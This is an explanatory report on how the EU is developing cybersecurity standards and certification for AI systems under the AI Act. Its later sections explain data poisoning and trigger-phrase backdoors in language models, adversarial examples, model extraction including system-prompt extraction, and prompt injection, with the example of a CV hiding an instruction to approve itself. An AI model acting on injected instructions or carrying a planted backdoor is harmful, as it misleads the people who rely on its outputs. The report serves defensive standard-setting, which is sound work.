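# Certifying the Cybersecurity of AI Systems in the European Union

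## What does it mean to certify that an AI system is secure?

In cybersecurity certification, an independent body examines a product against written security requirements and issues a certificate if the product passes. Buyers and public authorities rely on these certificates because they can rarely examine a product themselves. The European Union (EU) is still writing the requirements for artificial intelligence (AI). The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them secure. In May 2026, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC opened a draft standard, prEN 18282, for public comment. It should turn this duty into technical requirements.

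The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The AI model is the trained component that computes those outputs. The system also includes data processing, interfaces and other software. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under their own name. A system is high-risk if it falls under one of the uses or products subject to the Act's full requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement as examples.

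### Security presupposes an attacker

A product is secure to the extent that it withstands people who want to misuse it. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the text of the draft standard prEN 18282, defines an attack as any attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authorisation. An asset can be anything worth protecting, from a customer database to a trained model. Security engineers traditionally want to protect an asset's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The draft takes its definitions of these three properties from ISO/IEC 27000, an international standard on information security. A connected door lock that opens on a signal from the resident's phone can illustrate all three.

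Confidentiality means that information is not disclosed to unauthorised people or processes. The lock keeps a log of comings and goings, and a burglar who can read it can tell when the flat is empty. Integrity means that information is accurate and complete. The lock holds a list of phones that may open the door, and an attacker who adds a phone has compromised the list's integrity, even if nobody notices for months. Availability means that authorised users can access and use a system on demand. An attacker who jams the lock's radio can keep the resident out without stealing or altering any data.

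AI systems have the same kinds of assets, but the draft's definition of cybersecurity for AI systems, which CEN-CENELEC adapted from a recital of the AI Act, also covers attempts by malicious third parties to alter a system's use, behaviour or performance. This addition matters because a trained model's behaviour comes largely from data, and an attacker can sometimes change that behaviour without breaking into any computer.

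Many AI failures involve no attacker. Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023), in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, point out that a machine-learning system cannot be perfect in both precision (how many of its alarms are right) and recall (how many of the real cases it catches). It has to trade one against the other, so it will sometimes make wrong predictions. Accuracy describes how often it does so. Robustness, in the sense that concerns accidents, describes how well the system copes with bad conditions that arise by chance, such as a dirty camera lens, a sensor fault or an input unlike anything in the training data. In a security failure, somebody creates the bad conditions on purpose.

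The same wrong output can come from any of these causes. Bezombes and colleagues give the example of a training picture of a dog labelled "wolf". A tired worker or a saboteur may have mislabelled it, and the model learns the same thing either way. But the cause matters a great deal to whoever has to judge the system. If a lock jams on one frosty night in a thousand, the owner knows its failure rate and can decide to accept it. If a burglar can make the lock jam at will, that rate no longer measures the risk, because the lock can fail every time the burglar tries it.

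The European Commission, the EU's executive, requested specifications for standards in ten areas, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as three separate items, according to its *General FAQ*. In practice, engineers will find that these qualities overlap. Bezombes and colleagues distinguish between a narrow meaning of AI cybersecurity, which covers protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a broad one, which adds "trustworthiness" features such as data quality, human oversight and transparency. They adopt the narrow meaning but also consider the broad one, because a person who oversees a system to catch ordinary mistakes may also notice an attack, and records of where data came from help against both careless and malicious errors.

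AI is also a cybersecurity tool, which defenders use to build better security controls and respond to crime, and criminals use to make their attacks more sophisticated. Bezombes and colleagues treat both uses as separate subjects from the security of AI itself. The distinction is useful because people commonly use "AI cybersecurity" to mean all three. A model may be excellent at finding holes in other people's software and still be easy to manipulate. In the EU debate, a certificate of AI security concerns the AI system as a target of attack.

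### Standards, assessments and certificates

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), a list of security requirements becomes a standard when a recognised standardisation body adopts it as a technical specification for repeated or continuous use. Compliance with a standard is voluntary by definition. A European standard is one adopted by any of the three European standardisation organisations, which are CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications institute ETSI. A harmonised standard is a European standard adopted at the Commission's request for the application of an EU law that sets common rules for products.

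Even harmonised standards are voluntary. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised standards* page, manufacturers may choose another technical solution to show that they meet the law. Throughout EU product regulation, legislators set mandatory requirements in general terms, and standards offer one accepted way of meeting them.

The AI Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the Act's requirements. Depending on the system, the provider does this alone or with an outside organisation. An outside organisation that tests, certifies or inspects is called a conformity assessment body, and it becomes a notified body once a member state has designated it for the task and notified it under the law. Providers use the CE marking, also found on toys and chargers,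 to indicate that a product conforms, whether or not an outside organisation has examined it.

The British guidance for manufacturers, *Using harmonised standards to place CE marked products on the market*, describes the two routes for ordinary goods. Under "internal production control", the manufacturer checks the product itself. Under "type examination", a conformity assessment body verifies that the product meets the required standards and issues a certificate.

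Accredited bodies can also issue cybersecurity certificates outside this process, under a certification scheme, which is a set of rules, requirements and evaluation methods. The EU has one for ICT products, the EUCC. Each scheme has its own requirements, which may not match those in a harmonised standard.

Meeting a standard is different from holding a certificate, though marketing material can easily blur the two. A provider can follow every clause of a standard and document the work honestly but have no certificate, because no outsider has checked it. A provider can also hold a valid certificate that has no bearing on that standard, because the evaluators used a different list of requirements. Anyone told that a product is "certified" needs to know who examined it and against which requirements.

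Suppose a laboratory has examined the door lock and a certification body has issued a certificate. A buyer can learn from it which model and software version the laboratory examined, which requirements it used, how thoroughly it tried to break in, and when. Perhaps the lock encrypted its radio signals, refused guessed codes and accepted software updates only from its manufacturer. The certificate doesn't cover whether the door frame will survive a crowbar. The laboratory may not have examined the manufacturer's servers, the owner may choose 1234 as the code, and next month's update may introduce a new vulnerability. Someone may also invent an attack unknown to the laboratory. The certificate can still be accurate and useful, but it confirms only that a particular version of the lock met a particular list of requirements when it was tested, and people tend to read it as a promise that the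 house is safe.

CEN and CENELEC acknowledge the same limit for AI in the introduction to their draft, which states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the measures in the document do not guarantee protection against every possible attack.

### How a harmonised standard comes about

A harmonised standard goes through six stages, from the Commission's request to citation in the EU's Official Journal. So far, one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, has completed all six. It covers the quality management that providers must have in place. Because it concerns how a company organises its work, compliance with it does not show that any particular system can resist an attack. The draft standard prEN 18282 is at an earlier stage of the same process.

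A standard starts with a request from the Commission, which sets out what the standard must contain and by when, after consulting the standardisation organisations, stakeholder groups and the member states. The organisation that receives the request has one month to say whether it accepts. Since a 2022 amendment, EU law has reserved both that decision and the later decision on adopting the standard for representatives of the national standardisation bodies, such as Germany's DIN. For high-risk AI, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) recounts. They missed that deadline, and then missed the August deadline set by an updated request in June 2025. Partly because of this delay, legislators postponed the high-risk rules themselves, to December 2027 for some systems and August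 2028 for others, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

A committee then writes the draft. For AI, this is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend its meetings as counsellors and observers but do not draft. While the work continues, a "standstill" prohibits national bodies from publishing any new national standard on the subject that could interfere with it.

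The finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which national bodies publish it and anyone interested may comment. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* gives the dates of the twelve-week enquiry on the quality management draft as 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the German enquiry on the security draft ran from 15 May to 15 July 2026. The letters "prEN" mark a document at this stage. The cover of prEN 18282 carries a warning that it is not a European Standard and may change without notice, so a company that advertises compliance with it today is referring to a proposal.

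Normally the committee works through the comments, prepares a final text and sends it to the national members for a formal vote. KAN (2020), a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, explains that members can no longer make technical comments at that point. They can approve, reject or abstain. Approval requires at least 55 per cent of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65 per cent of the population of all the countries that voted. If a draft from a joint committee such as JTC 21 fails, the technical boards of both organisations decide what to do next under the CEN-CENELEC rules.

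AI standards may be adopted through a shorter procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional package from October 2025 that lets members skip the formal vote if the enquiry on a draft ends positively. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version of the standard. This saves months, but the first edition, which providers will build to, may not address sound technical objections. That is a real drawback in a field where new attacks appear all the time, and whether the faster procedure justifies it depends on how quickly the second edition follows.

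EN 18286 was formally approved on 11 June 2026, according to its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN and CENELEC published it in July. Every CEN and CENELEC member must then adopt the text unchanged as a national standard and, according to Small Business Standards' *How are standards drafted*, withdraw conflicting national standards. The membership extends beyond the EU to countries such as Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom.

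A published standard has no special legal effect under the AI Act until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The Commission first reviews whether the text matches the law. For some other laws it hires consultants to make this assessment, but for the AI Act it decided to do the work itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. EN 18286 passed this review, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records its citation on 14 October 2026, about three months after publication.

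Citation in the Official Journal gives a standard the presumption of conformity, which means that whoever follows the standard is assumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts a system which follows the standard has to show that the system falls short of the law. The presumption can be overturned, and the model clause used in EU product laws, quoted in ETSI's *OJEU citation EC checklist*, limits it to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". An annex to each cited AI standard will map its clauses to articles of the Act, so that readers can see which requirements it covers. KAN's *Presumption of conformity* cautions that even citation does not guarantee that a standard deals with every necessary aspect.

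In October 2026 the other standards in the Commission's request, including prEN 18282, were still under development, so no provider could yet use a harmonised standard to show that a high-risk AI system was secure. It remains open which attacks on AI systems the missing standard must cover and what it must require of providers. It is also unclear whether anyone can check compliance with it reliably enough to issue a certificate.

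## What did the EU's 2018 AI strategy say about security, and what did it leave out?

The EU's AI strategy of April 2018 lists attacks among the risks of AI but contains no security requirements. A follow-up plan in December 2018 said that these requirements needed to be specified, but not who should do it or by when. Over the next three years, the Commission and its advisers specified some of them. In 2023, ENISA published a review of how much existing standards could contribute.

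### The strategy and the plan of 2018

*Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), the European Commission's strategy, deals mostly with investment, skills and ethics, and mentions security in several places, usually in passing. Its list of risks includes "security (criminal use or attacks)", which covers both crimes committed with AI and attacks on AI. These call for different defences, but the Commission did not separate them. The Commission also wanted companies to test AI products, partly to ensure "security by design", meaning that developers build protection in from the start. It called for the quick adoption of the Cybersecurity Act, the law that now underpins EU security certificates, but its aim was to strengthen trust online in general. The strategy does not mention certifying AI.

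The Commission gave safety more attention than security. It pointed to existing EU rules on the intended use and foreseeable misuse of products, and to standards for AI-enabled devices that it wanted to develop further. It promised a report by mid-2019 on gaps in the safety and liability rules, but no such report on security. Its examples of research topics for after 2020 were explainable AI, unsupervised learning, and energy and data efficiency, and did not include protecting models from attack.

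The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* of December 2018, prepared with the member states, Norway and Switzerland, goes further and gives security its own section. That section separates three subjects: how AI could help the security sector, how to protect AI technologies from attacks, and how to deal with malicious uses of AI. The plan calls it "highly relevant to establish cybersecurity requirements for AI" and gives self-driving vehicles and the prevention of power cuts as examples. A footnote traces this principle to a September 2017 EU policy paper on cybersecurity. The rest of the section is about autonomous weapons.

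The most specific passage on security is in the annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Cybersecurity there means preventing abuse, such as hacking or manipulating an AI algorithm or tampering with the data it processes. The Commission also wanted mechanisms to help investigators when an AI system has been compromised. The plan links AI to security certification in one sentence, which says that requirements for AI cybersecurity "would need to be specified" and should benefit from the certification scheme under the EU framework the Commission had proposed.

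The annex contains no measures that follow from that sentence. The section ends with a list of actions, including the ethics guidelines, the report on safety and liability, and discussions about test environments with lighter regulation. None of them concerns security requirements. The annex announces two design principles, "ethics by design" and "security by design". The Commission promised to include the first in its calls for research proposals but made no such promise about the second. Even the "substantial funding" it sought for AI "for security purposes" was meant to prevent criminal and terrorist misuse of AI and to give the police AI tools.

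A company building software to balance a power grid in early 2019, an example close to the plan's own, would have learned from these documents that somebody might manipulate the algorithm or its data. The documents did not list the attacks to defend against or set any requirements to build to. If the company's security engineer had tested the software with an attack of her own, she would have had no agreed method and no limit on how many manipulated inputs could succeed before the product failed the test. An auditor would have had no criteria to audit against, and the Commission had named no organisation to do the checking.

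The Commission set up expert groups on ethics and liability, with deadlines, and could have done the same for security, even if a policy paper can't fairly be expected to include test methods. The plan also proposed up to €1.5 billion for large test sites. Without security criteria, such sites can be used to show that a product works, but not that it is secure enough.

### From ethics guidelines to a draft law

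In April 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group appointed by the European Commission, published guidelines that gave attack resistance its own heading, separating it from accidents and ordinary errors. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page summarises the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. One is technical robustness and safety, under which AI systems "need to be resilient and secure". According to data protection guidance from the EU-funded project PANELFIT, the group divided this requirement into four parts: resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility.

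The group also drew up a list of questions for developers, including whether they had assessed the forms of attack to which their system could be vulnerable and considered different kinds of vulnerability, such as polluted data or weaknesses in the physical infrastructure. This was the beginning of a threat list. But a developer could honestly answer yes after either an afternoon's discussion or six months of attempted break-ins. The group warned that compliance with the list was not evidence of compliance with the law.

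In its 2020 White Paper on AI, a consultation document that prepared the ground for legislation, the European Commission reported that more than 350 organisations had tested the list in the second half of 2019. Their feedback indicated that existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements, but that in many sectors it did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. Robustness and security were not listed among these gaps, but elsewhere in the White Paper the Commission described gaps in the law on security. For instance, it was unclear how far product liability rules applied to defects caused by weak cybersecurity. The Commission also gave the example of a children's smart watch. The watch may not harm the child directly, but if it is poorly secured, a stranger can use it to reach the child, and the authorities may find it hard to intervene because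 the product itself is not the source of the risk.

The White Paper proposed requiring high-risk AI to be resilient against both overt attacks and "more subtle attempts to manipulate data or algorithms". The Commission considered an "objective, prior conformity assessment" necessary, which could include testing, inspection or certification, and checks of the algorithms and the training data. A footnote names the Cybersecurity Act as one possible basis. Notified bodies could carry out the assessments, and testing centres could audit systems independently. ENISA's experience would help in assessing the threats. The Commission also noted that some AI systems go on learning in use, so assessors may have to examine them repeatedly, which is still a difficulty for any certificate.

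Also in 2020, *From technical to policy solutions*, a report by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, linked the robustness of AI to existing rules on cybersecurity and data protection. It treated robustness and explainability as key elements of a future regulation.

The European Commission proposed that regulation in April 2021, together with a revised Coordinated Plan. The package was meant both to promote AI and to address its high risks. The proposal mattered more for security than the plan did, because it would turn a policy aim into a legal duty. Bezombes and colleagues quote its main provisions. High-risk systems would have to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, technical solutions would have to include measures against data poisoning (tampering with training data), adversarial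 examples (inputs designed to make a model err) and "model flaws".

The proposal finally named specific attacks, but its short list omitted stealing a model and extracting private training data from it. Legislators added attacks on confidentiality to the final Act. Under the proposal, a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme would also be presumed to meet the security requirements, but no such scheme existed for AI.

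Another provision of the proposal depended on standards that nobody had written. Providers would have to state in the instructions for use the level of cybersecurity against which they had tested the system. A provider can report accuracy as a percentage, but there was no agreed scale for cybersecurity, and the proposal did not supply one.

### ENISA's review of the standards

In March 2023, Bezombes and colleagues set out to establish what standards could already contribute. They compiled an inventory of standards, published and in preparation, focusing on those from ISO and IEC, CEN and CENELEC, and ETSI because these could become harmonised standards. They then compared the most relevant standards with the three security properties (confidentiality, integrity and availability), with broader qualities such as transparency and oversight, and with the proposed AI Act. Experts convened by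 ENISA commented on the results.

The team studied documents and did not test any AI system. They refer to an inventory of more than 250 documents on AI standardisation, which they thought was probably incomplete. They report that the contents were almost impossible to obtain, especially for drafts, and when they couldn't obtain them they relied on the titles alone. Their findings about published standards are therefore firmer than those about work in progress.

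The analysis rests on the premise that AI is essentially software, so whatever applies to software can apply to AI with guidance on how to apply it. Three general standards seemed particularly useful. ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security, and ISO/IEC 27002 describes individual controls. Both are relevant to confidentiality, integrity and availability. ISO 9001, on quality management, helps mainly with integrity and availability.

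Data poisoning is their example of how this would work. Software quality standards already cover "data manipulation", but they don't mention that the same measures help against poisoning, so an AI developer may not make the connection. Guidance could make it explicit, and the developer would then verify where the training data came from, check that nobody had altered it on the way, and limit who could access it. General security standards already call for event logs and for staff to analyse them, and the proposed Act required high-risk systems to keep logs automatically. Those logs probably contain sensitive information, so they need protection too.

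The premise works well for attackers who have to get into a company's files or computers, but less well for those who show a finished model a carefully altered picture. Such an attacker may be an ordinary user who is allowed to submit pictures, so access controls won't help. Bezombes and colleagues accept that general standards, even with guidance, are not enough, and most of the gaps they describe concern how machine learning differs from other software.

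ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 apply to organisations, so a company can comply with both and still sell a model that nobody has tested against attempts to fool it. The right protection depends on what a particular system does and who might attack it, so the team recommended analysing each system separately. They suggested existing methods for this, including ETSI's procedure for analysing threats and ISO/IEC 15408, the Common Criteria on which the EUCC is based. They also noted that the proposed Act applied its security requirements only to systems whose use made them high-risk. Security engineers instead rate a risk by its likelihood and impact, and may find that two high-risk systems need very different protection.

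A gap in traceability affected most of the threats. Developers may collect data from many sources, then transform and augment it, and they often build on third-party models or code. If they find a poisoned file, they need to know which datasets contained it and which models learned from them. Quality standards trace processes, but tracing data and components through their whole life remained largely unsolved. The review is not quite consistent about the cause. Its analysis says that standards do not fully address the problem, while its conclusions say that several standards and drafts cover it well and that the gap is in practice. If the conclusions are right, writing more traceability standards would help less than getting developers to use existing ones.

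Testing and metrics posed a harder problem. A machine-learning model can receive too many different inputs for anyone to test them all, a small change in an input can produce a large change in the output, and engineers often can't see why. Tests during development can establish a certain level of accuracy, and metrics can later help users notice an attack. If a door lock with a camera normally recognises 98 per cent of residents and this falls to 80 per cent one week, the owner has reason to suspect interference. But a burglar who fools the camera once leaves the weekly figure almost unchanged. Bezombes and colleagues say that such checks detect large-scale attacks better than specific ones. More advanced measurements would first need reliable metrics, and the standards they examined did not yet cover all the metrics required.

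Some of the missing standards could not be written yet because the science was unfinished. Researchers were still studying adversarial examples, ways to measure robustness against them, and poisoning. Their results often could not be compared, so it was not always clear which defence worked under which conditions. Continuous learning, in which a system retrains itself on data it receives in use, was the most demanding case. An attacker can poison such a system relatively easily because it is very difficult to check the quality of the data in real time. A high-risk system that learns this way would need continuous data checks, monitoring, risk assessment and validation, and if necessary continuous certification. The team considered all this possible in principle, but how to do it still needed research.

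The AI Act proposal named two attacks, data poisoning and adversarial examples. The team thought the technology in both areas might be too immature for full standards. The Commission was about to require protection that standard-writers could not yet describe completely.

The review also found no standard that adequately defined the competence, including in cybersecurity, required of the people and organisations that test, audit and certify AI systems. Unqualified bodies could make bad assessments and even distort the market. Another risk was that cybersecurity and AI committees might write separate and possibly conflicting standards for the same quality, such as robustness. Some qualities can also conflict with each other, as when transparency gives an attacker useful information. Among their eight recommendations, Bezombes and colleagues therefore asked for common terms, a shared classification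 of attacks and formal links between the committees. They also wanted public money for research on countermeasures and a systematic approach to benchmarking.

### Which gaps have closed since 2023

The draft standard prEN 18282 most directly addresses the lack of AI-specific security requirements, but it only partly closes that gap while it remains a draft. Its definitions are some progress towards the common terms recommended in the review.

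EN 18286, an AI-specific quality management standard, fills a different gap but has the same limitation that Bezombes and colleagues saw in ISO 9001.

Work on the competence of auditors has made some progress. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023, and ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify those systems, in July 2025. The review had mentioned a project of this kind and expressed doubt that it would be sufficient. The doubt was reasonable, because a laboratory that tests the security of AI systems needs people who can poison a dataset and construct an adversarial example, and an auditor who can judge how a company manages AI may not know how to do either.

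## Which attacks on AI must a standard cover that ordinary IT security does not?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. CEN-CENELEC repeat this list in the scope of their draft standard. The list omits prompt injection, but the draft defines two forms of it and has a separate clause on threats to generative models.

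Ordinary IT security mostly prevents unauthorized access. These attacks use channels that an AI system has to leave open. Developers collect data from strangers, and users submit inputs and read the answers.

### Data poisoning

To poison training data, an attacker must get material into the data a developer collects. If the model is trained on the public web, publishing a page may be enough. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, which the developer is likely to notice. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Suppose a door lock with a camera is trained on data to which someone has added pictures of strangers wearing a yellow badge, all labelled "resident". The lock may pass every test and work for months, but still open for anyone wearing a yellow badge.

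*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' long-held assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of a model's training data, such as 0.1 per cent. If that were true, large models would be protected by the amount of text they learn from. The study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Larger models learned from proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. In these documents, a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. An attack counted as successful if the trained model produced gibberish whenever it was given the trigger phrase.

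The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent of that data, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage when developers adapt a trained model with a smaller set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse the rest. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack on Llama. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well as before on standard tests.

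The experiments have limits. Gibberish is simple to teach a model, and a backdoor that triggers more complicated behaviour may need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives commercial developers' safety training, though in one experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial language model, so applying the result to the largest models is an extrapolation.

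Even so, the study matters for how a standard is written, because a rule that capped unverified data at a small percentage of the training set would offer little protection. Spot checks wouldn't help much either. The largest training set would contain about 155 million documents if they were all as long as the poisoned ones, and an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

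Developers can filter data before training, record where it came from, and search the finished model for hidden behaviour. The attacker has to move first, which gives developers the advantage of inspecting the data afterwards. But filtering can miss some attacks. Souly and colleagues mention a method that teaches a model a chosen response that never appears in the training text.

The standards organisations do not yet agree on what counts as data poisoning. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) applies the term to malicious data in training datasets. CEN-CENELEC's definition also includes data that a system looks up while running, such as files in a company's document store. The wider definition seems better, because an attacker who can edit that store can change a chatbot's answers without altering the model.

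### Poisoned components

Companies that adapt somebody else's trained model inherit whatever it has learned. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with such a pre-trained component or publishes a poisoned one for others to download. The attacker does not need access to the victim's data or computers, and a single popular component can affect many products.

A security engineer can look for a backdoor in ordinary software by reading its code, but a model consists of millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can find a backdoor by reading them. A digital signature helps against one version of the attack because it proves that the file came from the named publisher and that nobody changed it on the way, but it can't show that the publisher's own training data was free of poisoned examples.

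The research that Souly and colleagues review does not settle whether a company that adapts the component can remove the backdoor through its own training. In one study of models with up to 7 billion parameters, backdoors that made the models produce gibberish survived two common kinds of later training. Another study found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, though the researchers had not planted them during the first stage of training. A provider therefore has reason to choose suppliers who document their data, to test the component before and after adapting it, and to limit the damage it could do if those precautions fail.

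### Adversarial examples

To define an adversarial example exactly, let x be the original input, written as a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, and let f(x) be the model's answer, which is correct. The attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), where every number in d lies between −e and e.

The bound e keeps the change so small that the right answer stays the same and a person would see no reason to treat the two pictures differently.

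A very simple model is enough to show why such changes exist. Suppose the lock's camera reduces a face to four brightness values between 0 and 1, and the model computes the score

s = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄.

The lock opens if the score s is above zero. A stranger's face gives the values (0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5), so the score is −0.2 and the door stays shut. Let e be 0.1. The attacker raises the values that count in favour of opening and lowers those that count against it by choosing d = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). The altered face has the values (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4) and scores 0.2, so the door opens. Each value changed by only 0.1, but all four changes raised the score, by 0.4 in total.

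The attack gets easier with more pixels. If the picture had 10,000 values, each with a weight of 1 or −1, and the score were again −0.2, changing each value by just over 0.00002 would open the door, and nobody could see the change. Random noise of the same size would almost never open it, because the positive and negative effects mostly cancel. The score would typically shift by about 0.002, far less than the 0.2 needed. This is why a model can work well despite dirty lenses and bad light and still be easy to attack.

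Many image models, though not linear overall, respond roughly linearly to very small changes in a given picture, so an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to fool it. An attacker without a copy can send the model many trial inputs and observe its outputs, or build a similar model and hope that inputs that fool it will also fool the original.

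The harm depends on what the system does. An altered face may fool a face recognition system into opening a door, and an altered file may get past a malware scanner.

One common defence is to generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model the right answers. Another is to prove that no small change to the input can fool the model. In the four-value model, changes of up to 0.1 can move the score by at most 0.4, so a stranger who scores −0.5 cannot get in that way. Such proofs are much harder for large networks, and they hold only for the kind and size of change that the engineer assumed. For example, the bound above does not cover a burglar wearing patterned glasses, because the glasses change a few pixels a great deal.

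The draft standard's definition refers to a "small perturbation" without giving a number, which is sensible because the right bound differs between systems. For text, there may be no right bound, since adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. CEN-CENELEC also define model evasion, in which an attacker alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, but that definition doesn't require the perturbation to be small.

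### Attacks on confidentiality

A model can leak information through its ordinary answers. CEN-CENELEC name three attacks that exploit this: membership inference, model inversion and model extraction. For all three, the attacker mainly needs permission to query the system, often many times.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on than on new ones. Someone who already has a patient's record can submit it to the model and check the confidence of its prediction. If the model was trained only on records from an HIV clinic's patients, high confidence may reveal that the person has HIV.

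In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to work out what its training data contained. With a face recognition model, the attacker can repeatedly adjust an artificial picture until the model assigns a high confidence score to a match with a particular person, and the result may resemble that person's face. Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text, which can include names and addresses.

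In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by querying it and studying its outputs. The four-value lock has four weights, and if it displayed its score, anyone could work them out from four well-chosen inputs. Large models take far more queries, and the copy is usually only approximate. The owner loses something that was expensive to build, and the attacker can use the copy to prepare adversarial examples in private, so a failure of confidentiality can lead to a failure of integrity. CEN-CENELEC extend the category to the extraction of hidden instructions, such as the system prompt that a company writes to steer its chatbot.

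Providers can limit what their systems reveal. A lock that only opens or stays shut reveals less than one that reports a score, and limiting the number of queries slows extraction. Providers can also leave sensitive records out of the training data or use differential privacy, a family of methods that add calculated noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. Each of these measures sacrifices some accuracy, convenience or information that honest users need. For example, a rejected applicant has good reason to ask how close the decision was, but that kind of detail also helps attackers.

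### Model flaws

The last item on the Act's list is a weakness rather than an attack, and the Act does not define it. It could plausibly be read as covering exploitable faults in what a model has learned. For example, a hiring model might learn that successful applicants often mention a certain sport. As long as nobody knows this, it is a problem of accuracy and fairness. Once applicants find out and add the sport to their CVs, it becomes a security problem too.

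Exploiting such a flaw can take little effort, since an attacker may notice it by chance or read about it on a forum. Fixing it is harder because there is no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining may remove the flaw but introduce another, so the provider needs to test the model again afterwards. In the meantime, the provider can restrict how people use the system or have a person check the decisions that the flaw could affect.

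The category overlaps with the others, since every adversarial example exploits some fault in what the model has learned. It may be most useful as a catch-all for weaknesses that the legislators could not foresee. That makes it hard to test for, because a laboratory can look for known kinds of flaw but can't certify that there are no others.

### Prompt injection

A program built on a large language model usually combines the developer's instructions, the user's request, and any documents the request concerns into one text. In prompt injection, an attacker adds their own instructions to this text, and the model may act on them.

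David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The AI Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, so the standard is meant for systems like this one.

CEN-CENELEC distinguish between direct injection, in which the attacker types instructions into the system, and indirect injection, in which the attacker places them in material that the system will read later. The applicant's CV is an example of indirect injection. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that the user in an indirect attack is usually the victim rather than the attacker, and that a single doctored web page can affect everyone whose assistant reads it.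 The instructions can also be in an image or a sound recording. Brodt and colleagues distinguish injection from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. An attacker often needs both, but injection alone is enough if the request looks harmless, such as a request to include a link in a summary.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack in which somebody types a database command into a field on a carelessly built website and the site runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection, because they only predict the next piece of text and have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Prompt injection may therefore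 never be fully preventable. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise writes that it is not a problem one can solve and then move on from.

This claim applies to current models, and a different design might one day overturn it. Researchers are training models to prioritize the developer's instructions and marking outside text so that the model treats it as data. These methods lower the success rate of attacks. But attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, so David C advises against relying on filters for known phrases and distrusts any product said to "stop" prompt injection.

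### What changes when the system can act

If a chatbot can only produce text, the worst result of an injection is a bad answer. But many assistants can now read email, search files, run programs and make purchases. An ordinary AI office assistant has all three features that, according to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), together let an attacker steal data: access to private information, exposure to text that a stranger may have written, and a way of sending information out.

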